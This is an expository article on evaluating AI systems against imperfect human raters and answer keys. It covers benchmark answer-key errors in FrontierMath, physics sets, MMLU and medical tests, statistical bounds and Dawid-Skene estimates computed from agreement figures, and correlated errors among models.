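Machine translation has a longer history of such comparisons, and more expert raters have overturned some of its claims. In 2019, the organisers of the annual WMT translation competition reported that one system had achieved superhuman performance translating from English into German. Antonio Toral repeated the evaluation for *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation at WMT 2019* (2020), with raters who had more expertise in translation and saw more of the surrounding text. He concluded that the system had matched the human translators but not surpassed them.

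*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem with the next year's competition. Professional translators who marked each error in context clearly preferred the human translations, while crowd workers had ranked the translations quite differently. Some automatic metrics, or programs that score translations, agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

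More recent metrics have also matched better raters. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human raters and metrics by how well they agreed with a set of reference ratings. The best metrics often ranked as high as the human raters or higher. Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics now judge translations as well as people do. Many metrics are trained on earlier human ratings, so they may have become good at predicting the average rater's scores, including the effects of any preferences that raters share for no good reason.

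Translation tests often use a human reference translation as a kind of answer key, and many metrics reward a system for staying close to it. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Haoran Xu and colleagues (2024) scored the references with metrics that do not need one. These metrics often gave higher scores to translations by GPT-4 or by the researchers' own model. If those scores are accurate, a metric that rewards closeness to the reference penalises some of the better translations. But automatic metrics may favour machine-like text, so human readers would have to confirm that these translations are better.

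### When a model of the judge beats the judge

Psychologists had compared expert judgment with simple formulas long before any of these tests. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all the studies, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians. The formulas could be based on past outcomes, so they might have reflected information that the clinicians didn't have.

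Lewis Goldberg removed that advantage in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged, from personality-test results, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the test scores that best reproduced that psychologist's judgments. The formulas therefore used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses.

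Goldberg then compared the psychologists' judgments and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. The improvement was small, but any improvement is surprising because each formula was an imperfect copy of one psychologist. The usual explanation is that a formula applies the same weights every time, whereas a tired or distracted psychologist may weigh the same test score differently from one patient to the next.

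Nobody could have discovered this from the psychologists' ratings alone. If a psychologist's own judgments are the standard, the psychologist is always right and every departure by the formula counts as an error. Some departures removed careless mistakes, but others may have removed real insights that a weighted sum could not capture. Only a comparison with the diagnoses could show that the formulas had gained more accuracy than they lost. The diagnoses were human judgments too, but clinicians had made them independently of the test ratings.

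A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses did much better, with a correlation of 0.46. The copies removed the psychologists' inconsistency but kept their mistakes about which test scores mattered. The same limit applies to an AI trained only on expert ratings.

### Can an AI take a rater's place?

Researchers increasingly use AI models as raters because they are much cheaper than experts. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon and colleagues (2025) proposed a statistical procedure for deciding when this is justified. At least three people label the same modest set of items. The researcher then sets one person aside, checks item by item whether that person or the AI comes closer to the others' answers, and repeats this for each person.

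The test gives the AI a margin because using the AI saves time and money. When the people are experts, the suggested margin is 20 percentage points, so the AI can count as ahead of a person even if it does somewhat worse. The AI passes if it comes out ahead of at least half the people, with enough data to rule out luck. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, the models passed in some cases and failed in others.

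A pass is good evidence that the AI can stand in for a member of this group, which is usually what a researcher who wants cheaper labels needs to know. It does not show that the AI is more accurate than the people it would replace. Suppose three labellers make the same mistakes on 25% of the items and are right on the rest, so that they agree on every item. An AI that is always right matches them on only 75% of the items and fails, even with the 20-point margin, while an AI that copies their mistakes passes easily. The web-page practitioners in Dooskin's study would have been a poor group for this test, because they agreed quite well but were right only about half the time.

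In many projects, different people label different items, so no single group has labelled them all. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure to such projects. It replaces one human answer on each item with the AI's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small amount. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, AI models passed in about half the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

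The paper also tested the procedure in simulations, where it made more correct decisions about replacing people than existing methods did. The researchers could count correct decisions because they had set the accuracy of the simulated people and AI themselves. With real raters, they would have needed true answers from another source.

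## How often is an expert-written answer key wrong where AI systems miss?

A mathematics problem with a numerical answer avoids most of the trouble with ratings. It has one right answer, and a program can check whether a system's answer matches the recorded one. But a person had to work out the recorded answer. When a problem takes a specialist several days, the specialist may make a mistake that few colleagues have the time or knowledge to notice.

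### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced it in *FrontierMath* (November 2024). More than 60 mathematicians, including Fields medallists, helped develop it, and expert reviewers checked every problem for mistakes and ambiguity. None of the six AI models that Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems. Epoch had a random sample reviewed again, and about 1 in 20 of those problems needed correcting.

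A year later the estimate had hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the original error rate at 7% and counted known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems. The best single run had solved 29% of the problems in the three lower difficulty tiers, and models had solved 57% at least once over 127 runs. Epoch expected more runs to raise that to 70% at most. Of the 30% left unsolved, it allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the other 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time.

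On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* web page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it released new scores. Version 2, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, which holds the hardest problems. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, leaving 338 in the benchmark.

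The early estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about eight. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because the 42% may include small defects as well as fatal ones. But even a third is more than six times the early estimate. The estimate was probably low because reviewers read the author's solution instead of spending days working out their own, and people who follow someone else's reasoning tend to accept its mistakes.

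Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 82.5% on the lower tiers of version 2 and 58.5% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro is newer than the model that scored 29%, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of the corrections. But if every faulty problem in the lower tiers had a wrong answer in the key, a perfect system could have scored only 57% on version 1. Some of the problems that Epoch had considered too hard for the models were probably just faulty.

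Correcting faulty questions sometimes changes how models rank. In GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, up to 5% of the questions are faulty. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised them. Strong models get nearly all the sound questions right on an easy test, so the faulty ones account for much of the difference between their scores. Real differences in ability can have a larger effect than faulty questions when the test is harder.

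### Three reasons for a recorded miss

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists assign recorded misses on six physics benchmarks to one of three causes. In a model error, the question and key are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer and the key are both right, but the program comparing them fails to match them. In a benchmark error, the key or the question is faulty.

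One grader error occurred on a problem in which three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, each ball weighs *P*, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the key has √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's answer. The grading program gave the model's answer zero because it measures how much two formulas differ in form.

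A question about the angles between four stars has a wrong answer key. It asks for the ratio (1 − cos *θ*₁₄)/(1 − cos *θ*₃₄), and the key gives −√2. The ratio cannot be negative, because no cosine is greater than 1. The author derived the right expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct value, 2 − √2.

Another question is how long an electron took to reach a detector, with 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds as the options, but no distance or speed is given. The answer key has 33, while the model's answer was that there wasn't enough information to tell. Ansari and colleagues count this as a benchmark error too, but here the question was incomplete, whereas in the star problem the key's answer was wrong. Only errors like the one in the star problem show that an expert's answer was less accurate than the model's.

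The table shows the results for the four benchmarks on which the physicists reviewed only misses by GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of the benchmarks draw on published exercises and examinations. The fourth, HLE-Physics, is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that experts wrote to test AI.

| Benchmark | Misses reviewed | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
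| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the three sets from published sources, 148 of the 152 misses were not the model's fault. In 91 of those 148, the expert and the model agreed, and the grader made the error. The expert could have been wrong about the answer in the other 57, which include unclear questions like the one about the electron. Grading was rarely the problem on HLE-Physics, where 86 of the 98 misses came from faults in the key or the question.

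A better grader does not help when the answer key is wrong. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, sampled 100 of GPT-5's answers to Olympiad-level mathematics questions on which an older AI grader and a newer, better one disagreed. The older grader was wrong in nearly all of these cases, but 11 of the questions had a wrong or incomplete key, and 3 were badly posed. One question with an incomplete key asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, none with a number above 3, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general answer that includes this pair, and the newer grader marked it wrong because it had been told to trust the key.

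### How many keys are simply wrong?

A study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, comes closer to counting only wrong keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of the test's questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other 6 remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other.

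One of the 69 questions is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

These keys were unusually suspect because all twelve models agreed on one answer. Without that agreement, the failure of every model to match a key is much weaker evidence against it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, that all 37 of its models had missed, and the key was right in most cases. There were only seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option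 was correct.

Even when models all agree on an answer that contradicts the key, the key may be right, because models can share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 134 of 1,500 questions about images, every usable model answer was the same and contradicted the key. It treats these questions only as candidates for human review. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspect questions from a graduate-level science test, which found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one.

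Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, separated wrong keys from other faults in medical questions. They gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 of the keys. They withheld the models' answers from Claude and required it to choose its own answer before judging each key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published keys, re-examined the 136 that Claude flagged and agreed with 125 of the flags.

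| Questions audited | Number | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit found fault with 61% of the questions that every model had missed, but judged the key wrong or outdated on only 18%. Many of the other faulted questions come from PubMedQA, where the answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe" and the dispute can be over how much doubt turns a "yes" into a "maybe".

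The rates in these studies differ so much partly because they depend on how accurate the models are. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of the questions and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is right half the time misses 52.5% of the questions, and errors in the key account for about a tenth of those misses. A model that is right 98% of the time misses only 6.9%, and errors in the key account for nearly three-quarters of them. As models improve, errors in the key will cause a growing share of their misses, even if the key stays the same.

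### What happens when auditors check only the misses?

Reviewing only the misses saves experts a lot of time, but it can only raise a model's score. An auditor may re-mark a miss as correct, but never looks at the questions where the model earned a point by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. Of the 900 questions with a correct key, the model gets 800 right. Of the other 100, it gets 50 right, repeats the key's mistake on 30 and makes a different mistake on 20. Its true accuracy is 85%, but it scores 83% against the key. A perfect audit of the 170 misses finds the 50 answers that deserved credit and raises the score to 88%. The audited score is three points too high, a larger error than the original two-point shortfall.

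Models do seem to earn undeserved points by matching wrong keys. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates from an expert review, MMLU-Redux, that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain some error. It suggests that a model that matches a key known to be wrong may have memorised it. Yue and Vance's comparison also included 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. All twelve models disagreed with the key in only 34 of these cases, so a search for unanimous misses would have left the other 51 wrong keys (60%) in place.

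Removing faulty questions makes the result even harder to interpret. Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 questions with benchmark errors from HLE-Physics, leaving 116 of the original 202. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because most of the questions it had been failing were no longer on the test. The model got about 96 questions right before the correction and about 91 after it.

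Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved a dropped question correctly despite the wrong key, so these were not simply questions it could not do. Its score on the original 202 questions would range from about 45%, if it got all 86 dropped questions wrong, to about 88%, if it got them all right. No exact score for the full set is possible because some of the 86 have no right answer.

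The physicists used a better method for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory. They checked every question, including those the model had answered correctly, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same questions, with the same grader. Stating a missing assumption might make a question slightly easier, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 26 points.

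The rise was larger on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, but its cause is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on all 70 challenges under the official grading. The physicists reviewed 56 and kept 54, and the model scored 87.5% on those 54. Repairs to the questions explain little of the rise, since the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 before anyone changed them. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to faulty official grading. But the official answers are secret, so the reviewers had to derive their own, and mistakes in the official answers would have produced the same gap.

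A partial audit can also be unfair to the systems whose misses nobody checks. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which a single word has to fit three clues. Its first review covered the rejected answers of only a few models and one person, which turned out to give them an advantage. The systems had produced 18,866 different answers marked wrong, too many to check, so a second review covered every remaining answer that had come up at least six times, and everyone was rescored. This is fairer, but a good answer that only one system found still counts as wrong, and a system better than all the others would give more of those.

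### Can an AI check the key for other AIs?

AI models helped with several of these audits, which could make them circular. An auditing model has probably learned from much the same text as the models under test, so it will tend to flag answers in the key that differ from theirs and miss errors that they share. The corrections would then move the key towards the tested models' answers and raise their scores, whether or not those answers were right.

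The 60 medical questions that every model had solved served as a control group. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged none of them, so it was not finding fault indiscriminately. With only 60 questions, its true flag rate on such keys could still be as high as about 5%. The control group also does not measure how well Claude detects a mistake that all the models share with the key, because Claude might share it too. No clinician ruled on any of the 125 flags, which Nananukul and Kejriwal released for clinicians to review.

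The risk is smaller in mathematics, because a person can often confirm an error much more quickly than find it. For example, anyone can check that 17 divides 85, no matter who pointed it out. So it matters that Epoch promised a thorough human review of the AI's flags on FrontierMath before releasing a corrected version.

The physicists' review fell between these two cases because, on the four benchmarks in the first table, they made the decisions but saw an AI-written preliminary review of each question. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 misses and disagreed on 56, which went to a third reviewer. On HLE-Physics, 13 of the disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. Even if all 13 had been decided against the model, it would have been at fault for at most 21 of the 98 misses, so these disagreements probably don't threaten the main finding. That finding could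 still be wrong if mistaken AI reviews persuaded both reviewers.

For CritPt, a single reviewer worked out the answer to each challenge, could use AI tools, and was responsible for verifying the result independently. If that check missed an error, the new key could contain the same mistake as the model under test, and the model would get a point for a wrong answer.

### Better than the key or better than experts?

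Checking only the misses is less of a problem when comparing a model with the key itself. When the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can affect the difference in their accuracy. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model was right and the key wrong on 50, while the key was right and the model wrong on 100. That difference of 50 questions accounts for the whole five-point gap between the key's accuracy of 90% and the model's 85%.

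By this measure, the twelve models' shared answers clearly beat MMLU's key. They were right on 61 of the 63 resolved questions, and the key was right on none. This result covers only questions on which all twelve models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. Where the models' answers differed from one another, some of them must have been wrong, and the key may have been right. To compare any single model with the key, researchers would have to resolve every question on which their answers differ.

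Being more accurate than an answer key does not make a model better than experts in general. A key contains what someone wrote down on one occasion. Whoever wrote the star problem would presumably have corrected the slip after a second look, and other physicists did find it. The corrected scores are strong evidence that the original ones understated what models can do on well-posed questions, but they measure agreement with the physicists who made the corrections, so they cannot show that a model knows more physics than those physicists.

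A fair comparison would also correct the experts' scores. On MedMCQA, one of the four medical benchmarks, Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an expert score of 90.0%, while their best models reached 83.8%. Across all four benchmarks, removing the flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. Nobody has regraded the experts, who may have lost points on the same faulty questions.

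## Can agreement figures alone show that a machine is better than its labellers?

Every audit that found a system right and its answer key wrong needed someone to work out the true answers. That takes experts a lot of time, and for many tasks nobody can do it. Agreement figures are much easier to get, because any project with several labellers per item already has them. Xu and colleagues make the strongest case that these figures can be enough to show that a machine is better than its labellers.

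The labellers' agreement with one another puts an upper limit on the average labeller's accuracy. The system's agreement with the labellers' combined answer puts a lower limit on the system's accuracy. If the system's lower limit is above the labellers' upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average labeller. This comparison doesn't require anyone to know the true answers.

### An upper limit for the labellers

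Two labellers who are both right about an item must agree on it, so they agree on at least as many items as they both get right. Xu and colleagues assume that a labeller is no less likely to be right on the items another labeller got right than on items in general. If the two have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, both are then right on at least *p*₁*p*₂ of the items. Averaging over every pair of labellers gives

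average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement).

The average includes each labeller paired with themselves, which counts as complete agreement and makes the limit higher than it needs to be. Leaving out these pairs gives a tighter limit, but it can be slightly too low if some labellers are more accurate than others. For example, if five labellers each answer 90% of a set of two-option questions correctly and make independent errors, any two of them agree on 82%. The limit is then 92.5% with the self-pairs and 90.6% without them.

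The assumption is fairly safe. It holds if the labellers are drawn at random from one pool and work separately, because people tend to be right on the same easy items. It could fail for a small panel of specialists who each know a different part of the subject.

### A lower limit for the system

The system also scores points by repeating mistakes in the labellers' combined answers, so its accuracy is at least as high as its score only if it corrects those mistakes at least as often as it repeats them. To ensure this, Xu and colleagues make a second assumption, that where the combined answer is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one. They call this rather mild, because even random guessing satisfies it.

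In the example, a majority vote of the five labellers is right on 99.1% of the items. A system that is 95% accurate, with independent errors, would match the vote on 94.2% of them. That is above the strict limit of 92.5%, so the method would certify the system. A system that is 92% accurate would match the vote on 91.3% and pass only the tighter limit.

When labellers share errors, the method is too conservative. Suppose half of each labeller's mistakes are common to all five, which raises their agreement to 90.5%. Even the tighter limit is then 95.1%, while a perfect system would match their vote on only 94.9% of items. The method could not certify a perfect system, but it would not produce a false claim either.

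Agreement figures can make a system look better than its labellers when it shares their mistakes. Suppose 20% of the items mislead 60% of people into the same wrong answer, and everyone gets the other items right. The average labeller is right on 88% of the items, and two labellers agree on 90.4%, so the limit for a large panel is 95.1%. A system that has learned to give the usual human answer matches the panel's vote on 100% of the items. This is above the limit, so the method certifies the system as better than the average labeller, but it gets every misleading item wrong and is right on only 80% overall.

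Systems trained on human labels can easily learn to repeat common human mistakes, as the top-scoring system on the document-sorting test RVL-CDIP seems to have done. Random guessing is therefore a poor model of how such systems behave.

### A test with known answers

Xu and colleagues checked their method on two tasks where they knew the correct answers. For each task they generated 100 images containing 20 to 40 coloured shapes and asked ten online workers to name either the most common colour or the most common shape. The average worker was right on 83.6% of the colour questions, which had three options, and 54.2% of the shape questions, which had five.

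The calculated limits were always on the correct side of the true accuracies. A neural network trained on 512 other images passed even the strict limit once the researchers combined the answers of more than four workers for colour and more than six for shape. The result was inconclusive for a weaker network that was only slightly better than the workers at colour.

Both assumptions also held. Workers were right on 85.0% of the colour questions that another worker had got right, slightly above their overall accuracy. When the workers' combined answer about shape was wrong, the stronger network was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These percentages would fit 17 and 11 images out of 19, so the weaker network's result is hardly distinguishable from 50%.

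But the workers had labelled only the test images, so the networks could not have picked up human mistakes in training. Although the experiment is a good check of the mathematics, it only weakly tests the second assumption, which is most doubtful for systems that learn from people.

### What the method certified

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on tests whose true answers are unknown. In SNLI, five people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In SST, three people rate how positive or negative each sentence is, on a scale of two steps (SST-2) or five (SST-5).

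| Test | Items | Strict limit for the average labeller | Tighter limit | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 10,000 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| SST-5 | 2,210 | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 |

The best systems passed both limits on SNLI and SST-2. Xu and colleagues report a confidence of 0.9999 for SNLI and 0.62 for SST-2, but they calculated both against the tighter limits. Against the strict limits, the same formula gives about 0.71 for SNLI and no positive confidence for SST-2.

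That formula is very conservative about chance. By ordinary standard errors, the 1.5-point margin on SNLI would be hard to explain by chance in a test of 10,000 items. The larger risk is that the second assumption is false, which none of the confidence figures account for. Suppose the combined answer is wrong on 5% of the SNLI items, and the system repeats 70% of those mistakes and corrects the rest. Its true accuracy is then 89.9%, below the strict limit, so the certificate no longer follows. The system might still be better than the average labeller, but the agreement figures would not show it.

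Nobody has established how often the best SNLI system repeated the labellers' mistakes. Its certificate also covers only one way of labelling one set of sentence pairs, so it does not contradict the conclusion of *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding in 2023.

The failure on SST-5 does not show that people were better. The tighter limit of 0.660 implies that two labellers chose the same step only about 44% of the time. An answer key made from the labels of three people who agree so rarely would probably give even an excellent system a low score. How positive a sentence is may also be a matter of judgment rather than fact.

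### Estimating accuracy from three imperfect sources

Xu and colleagues calculate limits on the accuracies, while an older family of methods tries to estimate the accuracies themselves. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure for estimating the error rates of several observers without knowing any true answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each item, and uses them to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough to estimate error rates without knowing the true answers, if doctors use both on two groups of patients with different rates of disease.

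The simplest case has three sources answering questions with two options. Assume that each source errs equally often whichever answer is true, and that all their errors are independent. For sources 1 and 2, define

*c*₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1,

which is 0 if they agree half the time and 1 if they always agree. The formula for agreement between independent sources then simplifies to

*c*₁₂ = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

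The other two pairs give similar equations. Multiplying the two that involve source 3 and dividing by the one that does not leaves

(2*p*₃ − 1)² = *c*₁₃*c*₂₃ / *c*₁₂.

Every term on the right side of the formula comes from agreement figures. Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time and a machine is right 95% of the time. The people agree with each other on 68% of the items and with the machine on 77%, so *c*₁₂ is 0.36 and the other two values are 0.54. The formula gives 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36 = 0.81, whose square root is 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95% for the machine. Assuming that each source does better than chance, the method correctly shows that the machine is far better than both people, without using any true answers.

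### How shared errors reverse the result

Suppose the two people make half their mistakes on the same items. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they agree on 80% of the items instead of 68%. The machine's errors are still independent of theirs, so its agreement with each person stays at 77%. *c*₁₂ is now 0.60, and the same method gives an estimated accuracy of 89% for each person and 85% for the machine.

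The method treats the people's extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it counts the machine's disagreement with them as error. The data can't reveal this mistake, because the pattern of answers would be the same if the people really were better.

| | People share half their mistakes | All errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each person | 80% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the machine | 95% | 85% |
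| All three agree | 67% | 67% |
| Machine disagrees with both people | 13% | 13% |
| One person disagrees with the other two | 20% | 20% |
| Machine is right when it disagrees with both people | 73% | 8% |

Using more items would give more precise estimates of the 67%, 13% and 20%, but it wouldn't distinguish the two worlds, because we would expect the same figures in both. Adding labellers can sometimes reveal shared errors, because there are then more patterns of agreement than the method needs for its estimates, and some may not match its predictions. But it cannot reveal a mistake that everyone makes every time, because the agreement figures would be the same if everyone were right.

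When the machine shares the labellers' errors, the method overrates it instead. In the first example, the method correctly rated the machine at 95%, but a machine that was only 80% accurate could have produced the same agreement figures if it had made enough of its mistakes on the items that people get wrong.

Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, tested a related method in simulations. He infers the raters' accuracy from their agreement, then calculates how probable each answer is for each item and compares the system's answers with the most probable ones. With three simulated raters who were each right 60% of the time on five-option questions, the method recovered a system's 90% accuracy almost exactly when its assumptions held.

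Lehner then made some items harder than others and some mistakes more common than others. This made the raters agree more often, so the method overestimated their accuracy, at 64% on average, and underestimated the accuracy of the better systems. With raters who were right only about 40% of the time, it could estimate a 90% accurate system's accuracy at around 60%.

Lehner regards such estimates as conservative. That is reasonable when the extra agreement is mostly among the raters, but it would not be if the system had learned the raters' mistakes. He recommends the method only where each rater judges the item independently, and warns against using it for forecasts.

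### Do AI models make independent mistakes?

AI models can label data cheaply, so a researcher might add some to the group of human labellers. This could lead to false claims that the models are better than humans. Suppose the two sources at 80% in the last example were AI models and the source at 95% were a human expert. By the same calculation, the models would score 89% and the expert 85%.

Models share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

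Mistakes in the answer key do not seem to be the main reason models appear to share errors, though they could contribute, since several accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same item. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate quantities and found an average correlation of 0.83 between two models' errors, or roughly 0.65 when extreme items count for less. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's entries as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%.

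*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such correlations reduce the value of a panel. He had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference collections, with the majority of 100 people's labels as the answer key. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

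*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. On the first collection the correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models missed the same 51 of the 1,000 questions in that collection. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Dawid and Skene's procedure was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another of the collections.

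"Wrong" here means different from what most people said. Half of the mistakes shared by all nine models came from calling sentences contradictory when most people had not, so models and people may partly be applying different standards. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. On questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.7 votes. Ambiguous questions therefore do not explain most of the problem.

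Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 models judging whether claims were true. In one comparison, which used judgments read from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Two models that are each wrong fairly often will both be wrong on some of the same claims by chance, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

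### What can be learned without true answers?

Logic can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the models' shared error, even if nobody knows which claims are true.

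The minimum can be far too low. On three of the datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, while the contradictions accounted for only 2% to 11%. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from unlabelled answers how often this happens, whether the answers come from models or people. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, agreement on the truth would become a shared mistake, but the recorded answers would be the same.

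Agreement is more informative on some tasks than on others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve problems separately. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and those shared answers were right 99.5% of the time. A mathematics problem with an open answer has countless wrong answers, so models that get it wrong will rarely give the same answer unless they have made the same mistake in reasoning.

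All four models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, 3.0% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, which has at most ten options per question. Part of the 14.3% may come from how Liu ran or graded the test, because the panel's combined answer was right on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which is surprisingly low for such strong models. On GPQA, Liu traced the shared mistakes to conventions and rules of thumb that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

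These results make agreement look trustworthy for competition mathematics, but Liu needed an answer key to discover that. Someone with only the models' answers would have seen unanimity on all three tests, but could not have known that unanimous answers were correct 99.5% of the time on one test and 77% and 70% of the time on the other two.

### How many true answers are enough?

In the three-source example, a small number of true answers can show which of the two worlds we are in, which no amount of agreement data can do. If a researcher obtained the true answers to 20 items chosen at random from those where the machine disagrees with both people, they would find the machine right on about 15 in the first world and about 2 in the second. The researcher could also replace one of the people with a source that goes wrong for different reasons, such as a blood test in place of a second reader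 of the same scan. But the evidence that the sources' errors are independent would then come from knowledge of how blood tests fail, not from the agreement figures.

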